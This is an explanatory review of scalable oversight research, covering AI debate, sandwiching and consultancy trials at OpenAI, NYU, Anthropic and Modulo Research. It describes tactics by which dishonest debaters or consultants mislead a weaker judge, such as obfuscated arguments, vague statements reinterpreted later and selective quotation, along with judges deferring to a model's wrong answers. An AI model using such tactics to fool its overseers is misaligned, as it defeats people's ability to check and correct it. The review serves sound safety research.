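# Scalable oversight research outside the frontier labs since 2021: universities, fellowships and the UK AI Security Institute

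## What scalable oversight is and who worked on it in 2021

Scalable oversight is a set of methods that let a weaker judge correctly reward or assess a more capable AI system. The judge is the person, or the weaker model standing in for one, who decides which answer is right. For example, a clerk choosing between two summaries of a contract is a judge.

The need for such methods comes from how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as the people can tell a good output from a bad one.

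Suppose an official asks a model for a hundred-page report on whether quantitative easing worked. She can check the prose, the tone and a few of the citations, but she cannot redo the economics or tell which studies the model left out. If her score is used in training, it rewards whatever makes a report look right to a reader like her. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk he gave while a researcher at New York University (NYU), describes a similar case, a big report on policy or science whose reader does not understand the science. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in the *Cognitive Science* part of its research agenda, gives the example of a model writing code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

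Some tasks are easier to oversee than others. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block, and a machine can copy her. She cannot demonstrate a backflip for an oddly built robot, but she can recognise one. She can neither write the report nor recognise a good one, but she might still be able to judge a flaw in it if somebody pointed it out. Most scalable oversight methods build on that possibility, replacing a judgment people cannot make with smaller ones they can.

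### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the idea into a game. All three then worked at OpenAI. The rules are short:

1. Two AI agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.
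5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each plays to win.

Their running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge can't decide when to stop by how certain she feels, because she would have felt certain of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third. Alice also can't change her answer to Hawaii without losing, because Bali was an adequate reply to Alaska.

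All the possible points and replies in a debate form a tree far too large to show a person, and a single debate follows one path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the score at the end. For the hundred-page report, each agent would submit a whole report and then reveal only the passages in dispute.

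The hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar must keep the whole story consistent, while an equally able opponent can choose which part to attack and needs to expose only one flaw, provided that the judge can recognise it. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, and agents that train by playing against copies of themselves should move towards it. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an open empirical question. They also proved a result about idealised debates in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve.

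Debate in this form is a way of training models. After training, a user can read the answer from step 2 and skip the argument. Most later experiments have instead run debates with already trained models or with people and measured how often the judge was right, which tests the original proposal only indirectly. They also usually make the two sides defend opposite answers, whereas the 2018 rules let both agents tell the truth.

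The evidence for debate in 2018 was slight. In one experiment the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could commit at the start to whichever of the nine false digits worked best. When the liar could change its answer midway, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice truthfully pointed to the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass, and Alice would answer that grass would also show green at the edge of the rectangle she had drawn. They found lying extremely difficult,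 but they ran no formal trial.

They also had doubts about the judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and one path through the tree may not change their minds. A judge may also fail to follow the argument. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the agents can narrow the disagreement to a single inference, but that inference may still be full of terms the judge doesn't know.

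### How to test a method before the machines arrive

In 2021 no model was better than experts at work like the official's report, and if one had been, nobody could have graded the people judging its work. Ajeya Cotra, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this that year, called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, described the design in full and ran a first, simplified experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model sits between two groups of people in how much it knows. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable work out of it using the method being tested. Experts, who know more than both, take no part until the end, when they grade the result. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot without consulting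 a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would then grade the advice. If the non-experts reach expert quality, there is some reason to think the method would also work where no expert exists, though no sandwiching experiment can check that extrapolation.

Finding a task with the right three levels of skill is difficult, so many researchers create the gap artificially by giving the experts material that the judge does not see. This is called information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the most common version, the debaters have read a science fiction story, and the judge must answer a question about its plot from their arguments and a few short quotations. General knowledge does not help the judge because the story is invented.

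Keeping the story from the judge is convenient but has two weaknesses. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a study from Google DeepMind, point out that a superhuman system would probably differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what it has read. A judge who hasn't read the story can understand any passage once she sees it, but she may not be able to understand a proof. The second weakness, raised in Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, is that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore their arguments.

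*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The judge questions a single expert, who is randomly assigned to defend either the right answer or the wrong one. If the story's captain left his ship willingly and the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, the consultant quotes the passages that make the captain look like a prisoner. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one persuasive system faces one rater who cannot tell whether it is honest.

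Because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, however much the consultant knows. Kenton and colleagues grant that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for judging debate. A stronger baseline is what Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly nine times in ten, a judge who always believes it scores 90%. But she also accepts all of its mistakes, and training on her approval would entrench them. Kenton and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in their model judges, which were as convinced by consultants that had chosen the wrong answer as by those that had chosen the right one.

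Open consultancy is also closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots, because a chatbot normally picks its own answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer to the judge in a consultancy.

### When nobody can find the flaw

By the end of 2020 OpenAI had the most extensive experience of debate between people, and it was discouraging. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had set human debaters, paid contractors among them, to argue over physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published that December, describe a series of tricks that dishonest debaters discovered and the rule changes that followed. One trick was ambiguity: say something vague, then decide later what it meant. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a saved copy of the debater from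 the moment of the vague statement. (A program can be copied in this way. A human debater cannot, so trials with people can only imitate the rule.)

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for one trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could build an argument with many steps, nearly all of them sound, that contained a fatal error. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong.

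Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, and cites a standard test along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. One of those two statements must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know where the factors lie. The dishonest debater likewise claims that there is a mistake somewhere in the honest proof, so the judge sees two long arguments and two debaters who each say the other's contains an error they cannot locate.

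A judge who checks steps at random will usually miss the error. If one step in a thousand is wrong and she has time to check ten, she finds it in one debate in a hundred.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge can learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They worried more about the physics arguments, and gave a recipe for producing such arguments on demand. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then does the same with the sub-claim. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked on every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and fragile, so a judge could not identify a dishonest argument by its length alone.

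The evidence for this is a handful of worked examples from one subject, and nobody had systematically tested whether fresh experts could find the errors in the arguments. Still, the problem is fundamental for the 2018 proposal, because one path through the tree is good evidence about the whole only if the honest side knows which path to take. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that were short enough to search for a flaw or that would hold up despite a few flaws, and they thought many important decisions depended on neither kind.

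### Who could work on this in 2021

In 2021, most of the people working on scalable oversight were at AI companies. Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI when she explained debate on the podcast AXRP in April 2021. Christiano had recently left OpenAI for theoretical research. Amodei had also left, and co-founded Anthropic that year. When Bowman and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they found little empirical work, and the two exceptions they named both came from OpenAI. Outsiders had contributed proposals on paper, including Cotra's sandwiching and market-making. Market-making, which Evan Hubinger of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2020, is a relative of debate in which a single debater tries to shift the judge's belief as far as it can.

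To run experiments, outsiders needed models that could argue. Even OpenAI's researchers had lacked them in 2018, when language models were too weak to try debate at all, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. This gap closed fastest. By 2023 Michael and colleagues at NYU could rent a version of GPT-4 from OpenAI that took in 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, several times the length of the stories they used. The next year Michael's group was training its own debaters from Llama, a model that Meta lets others download and modify. Access to a model did not guarantee a good debater, though. Bowman recalled in his talk that the NYU group had begun with human debaters because the models were not yet reliable enough to be interesting.

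They also needed people to act as judges, and money to pay them for weeks or months. Anthropic hired its participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and NYU hired members of its student debate team.

Good questions were scarcer, because experts must agree on the answer and a non-expert must be unable to find it alone. Ordinary test sets rarely meet both conditions, but QuALITY, released by Bowman's group at NYU at the end of 2021, did. It asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. On its hard questions, most readers with 45 seconds to search the text answered wrongly, while every reader with unlimited time answered correctly. GPQA, led by David Rein at NYU, followed in 2023 with questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts from other fields did badly on them even after half an hour or more with a search engine. Companies used these university test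 sets in their own research, and Google DeepMind's 2024 study used both.

The labs' capacity for training did not spread in the same way. Michael said in his 2024 talk that debate would probably need the sort of investment in human feedback and computing that RLHF already receives, and that the places most able to attempt it already had a lot of both.

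## Sandwiching and early debate trials with human subjects, from 2022

The first debate trials at NYU built on a reading test that Bowman's group had developed there. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that neither people nor machines could answer by finding one key sentence. They gathered 381 texts. Three-quarters were stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest were magazine articles and other non-fiction.

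Freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. Two groups of readers then answered the questions, one with unlimited time and the other with only 45 seconds. Writers earned a bonus for each question that most of the timed readers got wrong and those with unlimited time got right. Half of the 6,737 questions in the final set are ones that most of the timed readers got wrong. The process was expensive, at $9.10 a question.

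The official answers are good but not perfect. When three new readers with unlimited time voted on a sample of the questions, their majority choice matched the official answer 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard half. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tried in 2021 scored 55.4%.

Researchers can turn a competent reader into a weak judge of these questions by hiding the text or by setting a time limit. The trials of 2022 all used a time limit, while the live debates that NYU ran from 2023 hid the text. A judge with a time limit has the whole story but only one to five minutes to use it. She can search for a name, or read the lines around a quotation to check whether it means what a debater claims, but she cannot follow the plot.

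QuALITY questions suit debate less well than their difficulty suggests, because a judge who is given the right paragraphs may not need to hear a debate. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reuses 202 of the questions and reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by finding the right paragraphs. In only about a quarter of their ratings on the hard questions did the unhurried readers judge that a third or more of the text was needed.

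### One argument for each side

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a minimal form of debate, with one short argument for each of two answers and no replies. Harsh Trivedi was at Stony Brook University and the other six authors were at NYU. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung Research, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

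The researchers reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and a wrong one that had either fooled hurried readers or been judged the best decoy by careful readers. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the option they were assigned, in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned ten cents if it was right and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

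One question was what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending this answer quoted his surprise when a woman recognised him. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending that answer quoted a line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that he cared nothing for symbols of prestige and wanted only enough to live on. A judge with a minute and a half would have trouble saying what was wrong with this reasonable argument.

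The researchers recruited 194 judges through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and gave them 90 seconds for each question. All the judges could search the story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw both writers' quotations, and in a third they saw the quotations and the arguments. Guessing would have scored 50%. On the questions whose wrong option had met both tests for a good decoy, about half of the total, judges scored 68.0% with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

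Each writer had picked the quotations that best supported one side. The trial therefore arguably found a benefit from evidence chosen by opponents, but no further benefit from what the opponents wrote about it.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result. Judges who saw arguments typically finished in 57 seconds, and in a pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made little difference to such judges. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after being misled. These 21 were about as accurate as the others. Judges in general slightly preferred longer arguments, whichever side the arguments supported.

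Parrish and colleagues favoured the explanation that each writer had worked alone and so could not point out flaws in the other's argument. The case for debate depends on lies being easy to refute. They suggested that debate might need more than one turn.

### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues next tried adding a second turn of debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a new group of freelancers wrote a reply to every argument. Everyone on the team except Trivedi was again from NYU.

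In one story an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer took this as a hint of bounty hunters, who would want the captives in good condition. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can check that by searching the text, so a second turn ought to help in cases like this.

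The researchers hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. All the judges had the story and the quotations. On some questions they also saw the arguments, gave an answer, then saw the replies and answered again. They could abstain, and the bonuses made it worthwhile to answer only when they were at least 60% sure.

Without arguments, the judges' second answers were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that answering was worthwhile only if a judge was more than 75% confident. Judges abstained more often, and their error rates were nearly the same, at 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

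Parrish and colleagues attributed the result more to the questions than to the quality of the writing. They reread a sample and gave every type of argument and reply an average above seven out of ten, and about nine in ten replies addressed the argument they were meant to answer. When one answer was plainly false, the writer defending it had to mislead or lie, and was at a strong disadvantage. But many questions asked about something like a story's mood, where both answers were defensible to a degree, so neither side was lying and replies had no lie to expose. The researchers confined their conclusion to reading comprehension and thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

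The design also left the arguments little room to improve the judges' accuracy. The judges were the best half of a group of hired readers, had five minutes and the key quotations, and were right about four times in five when they answered without arguments. Because the exchange was fixed in advance, a judge could not ask a writer to explain a puzzling argument, and an honest writer could not respond to a misleading reply.

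### Anthropic's sandwiching experiment

The reading test and both debate trials were NYU's work. Samuel Bowman, the senior author of the NYU papers, led the next experiment, a sandwiching study published in November 2022, at Anthropic. It used Anthropic's model and took one of its two tasks from NYU. Although the 2022 study was Anthropic's, three of its authors worked at Surge AI and one had been an independent researcher. Ethan Perez, an author of the first debate trial, also worked on it.

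The experiment tested whether people chatting with an unreliable model could do better than either the people or the model alone. It did not test debate. The two tasks were QuALITY, with a five-minute limit, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be a helpful assistant.

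Surge supplied ten participants, five for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person on each task from the results. One, who appeared to be exceptionally good at trivia, had scored 84% on MMLU unaided, while the rest averaged 57%. The other, apparently an exceptional speed-reader, had scored 89% on the timed stories, while the rest averaged 49%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, which was a reason to exclude them, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that doing so made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help.

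The remaining four on each task answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Guessing would have scored 25%.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
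| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used a second model to choose among the attempts. People using the model still scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks.

The participants credited their questioning technique. On MMLU they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, and they reset the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. One participant had to classify a clause in a land sale that limited building to plots of two acres or more. They asked the model what a negative covenant was, then what an affirmative covenant was, then which term fitted a limit on plot size, and finally reset the chat and asked the original question. On the stories, participants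 asked the model for quotations and checked them against the text.

Chatting with the model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. Even when the group's combined vote had the maximum possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and did not recommend the method for anything important. They had told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when overseeing a system that knows more than every expert. They also noted that participants sometimes accepted confidently stated falsehoods because they could not check them.

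### Deferring without checking

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts, which Bowman gave them, to see whether the participants had caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Gabriel Recchia works at Modulo Research, an independent group, and his co-authors were at Princeton, Georgia Tech, Kathmandu University and elsewhere. Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures funded the work.

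On MMLU, participants who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The gap was wider when Anthropic repeated the experiment with a stronger model (3.61 messages compared with 5.80), according to the longer version of the paper, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, *Confirmation bias*.

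This pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and go with the model on the rest. Suppose a person takes a test of 100 questions, each with four options. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right, so she scores 55. A model scores 70, and it is just as likely to be right on the questions she knows as on the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model's answers to the other 60, of which 42 are right, she scores 82. That is 27 points more than she scored alone and 12 more than the model.

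She did this without assessing any of the model's answers. The model made 30 mistakes. She avoided 12 because she already knew those answers, and she copied the other 18.

With a model that scores 98, she still answers her 40 questions correctly, and on average 58.8 of the 60 answers she copies are right, for a total of 98.8. She adds less than one point to the model's score, and nothing if the model also knows everything she knows. The method therefore stops working as the model improves, which an oversight method is not supposed to do.

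Anthropic's MMLU results fit this arithmetic surprisingly well. Someone who scores 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43% of the answers. If she answered the other questions by copying a model that was right on 57.2% of them, she would score 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because people and models tend to find the same questions easy, and because the participants often got more out of the model than its first answer. Still, a gain of that size can be explained without any skill at cross-examination.

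The message counts are weaker evidence than they may look, because people ask more about questions they find hard and also get those questions wrong more often. Long conversations would therefore go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues claimed only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement. It does not explain the result on the other task, QuALITY, where participants would not have known the plots of the obscure science fiction stories in advance and the number of messages was the same for right and wrong answers. Participants could check the model's quotations against the text, and their ten-point gain over the model still stands.

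### Taking away what the person knows

Recchia and colleagues wanted to test the effect of questioning the model by itself, so they needed questions that participants couldn't already answer. They used two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary trial, they gave four questions each to 192 people recruited online, along with the tips that Anthropic's participants had found useful. Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before talking to the model, GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, which fixed its score at 75%.

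Half of the participants only chatted with the model. They scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. The other half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, much like the one-turn debates at NYU. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with chatting alone.

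One encouraging result from Recchia and colleagues was that, when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Still, these are the cases oversight is meant for, and an average over all questions mostly hides them when the model is wrong only a quarter of the time.

They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had simply switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. So people can sometimes find a model's errors by questioning it, but looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently mistaken or could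 lie consistently.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main trial gave people much more help. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in the same subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave their final estimates. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, again 75%.

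Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, and GPT-4 made the useful suggestion of checking what each of the two words meant. But on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

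The suggestions did not help. People who received them scored 73% and people who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with suggestions did slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered $15 for every correct answer, and the difference disappeared among the remaining 39 people.

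Neither group averaged more than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4, although the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total, at 20 minutes a question.

After looking things up, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even on the questions where it was wrong. The offer of $15 did not prevent this. One participant found nothing online that contradicted the AI and wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The suggestions did not make people more sceptical of GPT-4's wrong answers. Compared with the other group, people who had the suggestions moved just as far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, and less far when it was right.

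Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up no objection, but research that is read correctly should on average lower confidence in a false answer, and here confidence rose. Another possible explanation is that the material easiest to find online misled participants in the same way; the result involves only 12 questions, all of which GPT-4 got wrong. Randomly assigning some people to do the research before seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations, but the trial had no such group.

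The study had a small comparison group of ten people, not randomly assigned, who answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the scores suggest that seeing GPT-4's answer may lower careful researchers' scores towards its level as well as raise those of weak researchers.

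Recchia and colleagues state that their null results apply to the simple methods they tried and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Every question had two options, no judge was chosen for expertise, and neither trial included a multi-turn debate, though Modulo later studied debate as well. The researchers thought the bias might be weaker with expert judges or stronger methods.

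Recchia and colleagues criticized the baselines used in the wider field. Most debate experiments had used consultancy with an assigned answer, which is a weaker baseline than open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. They recommended open consultancy as a baseline and suggested that some experiments show judges the system's own answer before the oversight begins, because in practice judges will often know it or be able to guess it.

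## New York University's debate experiments, 2023–2024

Samuel Bowman, the senior author of the two trials in which written arguments failed to help readers, started NYU's Alignment Research Group in 2022 and led it until 2024. In a post on NYU's website, he called the possible harm from language models catastrophic and wrote that "it doesn't look like we're prepared to manage that risk." The group shares people and projects with the university's data science centre, its linguistics department and two machine-learning labs. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein led the group's first large debate study, and Samuel Arnesen led the second.

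The group had close ties to companies. By 2023 Bowman worked at Anthropic as well as NYU, and Rein also worked at Cohere, a company that builds language models. The slides for Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* list the NYU projects' funders as Schmidt Futures, the US National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple, Open Philanthropy and BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk. OpenAI provided free use of its models for the debate studies.

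NYU and Anthropic worked from a shared plan that Bowman had written with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic. In this version of debate, the two AI debaters also answer the judge's questions and support their factual claims with evidence she can check, such as a scientific paper or code she can run. Training rewards each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. If neither makes a satisfactory case, the judge should stay at 50%. Bowman was content for many debates to end that way, as long as the judge was right whenever she was confident. She would practice judging on questions with known answers before moving on to questions whose answers nobody could check, and Bowman called it a big open question whether her skill would carry over.

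### Students argue over hidden stories

For the first study, Michael and colleagues hired twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team to argue in place of AI models. Six of the researchers and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument also took part. All nineteen debated and judged between February and August for hourly pay. Bowman recalled the students coming in for several hours a week.

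The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY, the group's reading test. Michael and colleagues kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of the story. Each debate had two possible answers, the right one and the best decoy. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. A session went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and says how likely she thinks each answer is.
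2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters reply in turn. The software shows the judge both replies together, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would give him away.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge decides to stop.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters a round. Up to 250 of them could be quotations, which the software checked against the story and highlighted. In the consultancy sessions, the lone expert could write twice as much, so that the judge received the same amount of text per round.

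The scoring rewarded judges for reporting their probabilities honestly. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she had asked for another round. Before the deduction, a judge scored −0.32 if she gave the right answer 80% and −6.64 if she gave it 1%. A judge who stayed at 50% and never asked for another round scored −1. The deduction discouraged judges from prolonging a debate just to see more of the story.

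In one debate, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted them as scapegoats, and the decoy was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer a 30% probability. She then asked the honest debater how the Cubans had been framed, and he quoted a later passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice taken from their table into a stolen car. The dishonest debater never responded to this, and the judge finished at 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant defended the decoy with much the same account of the arms sale. Nobody was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Michael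 and colleagues picked these two transcripts because they show the difference between debate and consultancy so clearly.

They ran 413 sessions in all, some with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
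| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies. The debates were 68% as long and revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8% in consultancies), so the judges' higher accuracy did not come from seeing more of the text. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

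Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. It was smallest in human debates, but judges in every setting were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes such mistakes heavily, so the average score for human debate was only a little better than the −1 for declining to judge. In the three other settings, the average judge would have scored better by declining immediately. A plan that depends on judges being right whenever they are confident needs better calibration than this.

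The evidence for the ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is not very strong. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.0487 after adjusting for differences in the judges' skill. The researchers only thought of the consultancy comparison in June, four months into the study, so the two kinds of session had somewhat different participants. Accuracy also varied widely between judges. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

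### Why better experts helped one method and hurt the other

Judges were about as accurate in debates as in consultancies when GPT-4 was the expert. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues considered the human experts more skilled, so they took these results as a sign that debate would work better, and consultancy worse, as AI systems became better at arguing.

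The case is clearer for consultancy getting worse as consultants become more skilled, because a consultant is dishonest half the time and a skilled one is harder to catch. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. GPT-4 did so in only 13%, and judges were more accurate when it was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Participants learned to expose its lies by asking for a summary of the whole story, which could give away the right answer, or by asking about the opposite answer. A human consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say there wasn't any.

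Both sides in a debate can use the same skill. GPT-4 was bad at debating as well as at lying. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of its quotations in debates were repeats, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much worse at answering its opponent. Skilled human debaters showed the judge more of the story and disputed each other's interpretations of it.

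The human experts and GPT-4 differed in more than skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may be why it was so bad at lying, and Michael and colleagues may not have found the best instructions for it. Neither GPT-4 debate nor GPT-4 consultancy differed significantly from human debate or human consultancy. The evidence for a trend with skill is weak, with only two data points each for debate and consultancy, even if there are good reasons to expect one.

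To see what might improve with practice, the researchers reviewed every human session that ended in the wrong answer, about two dozen debates and two dozen consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem that more skilled consultants would make worse. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked an important piece of evidence, which better debaters would do less often. The judge missed a clear argument in 38% of the failed debates. In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or just after changing her mind, before anyone could respond to her reasoning. A simple rule requiring one more round would address this early stopping.

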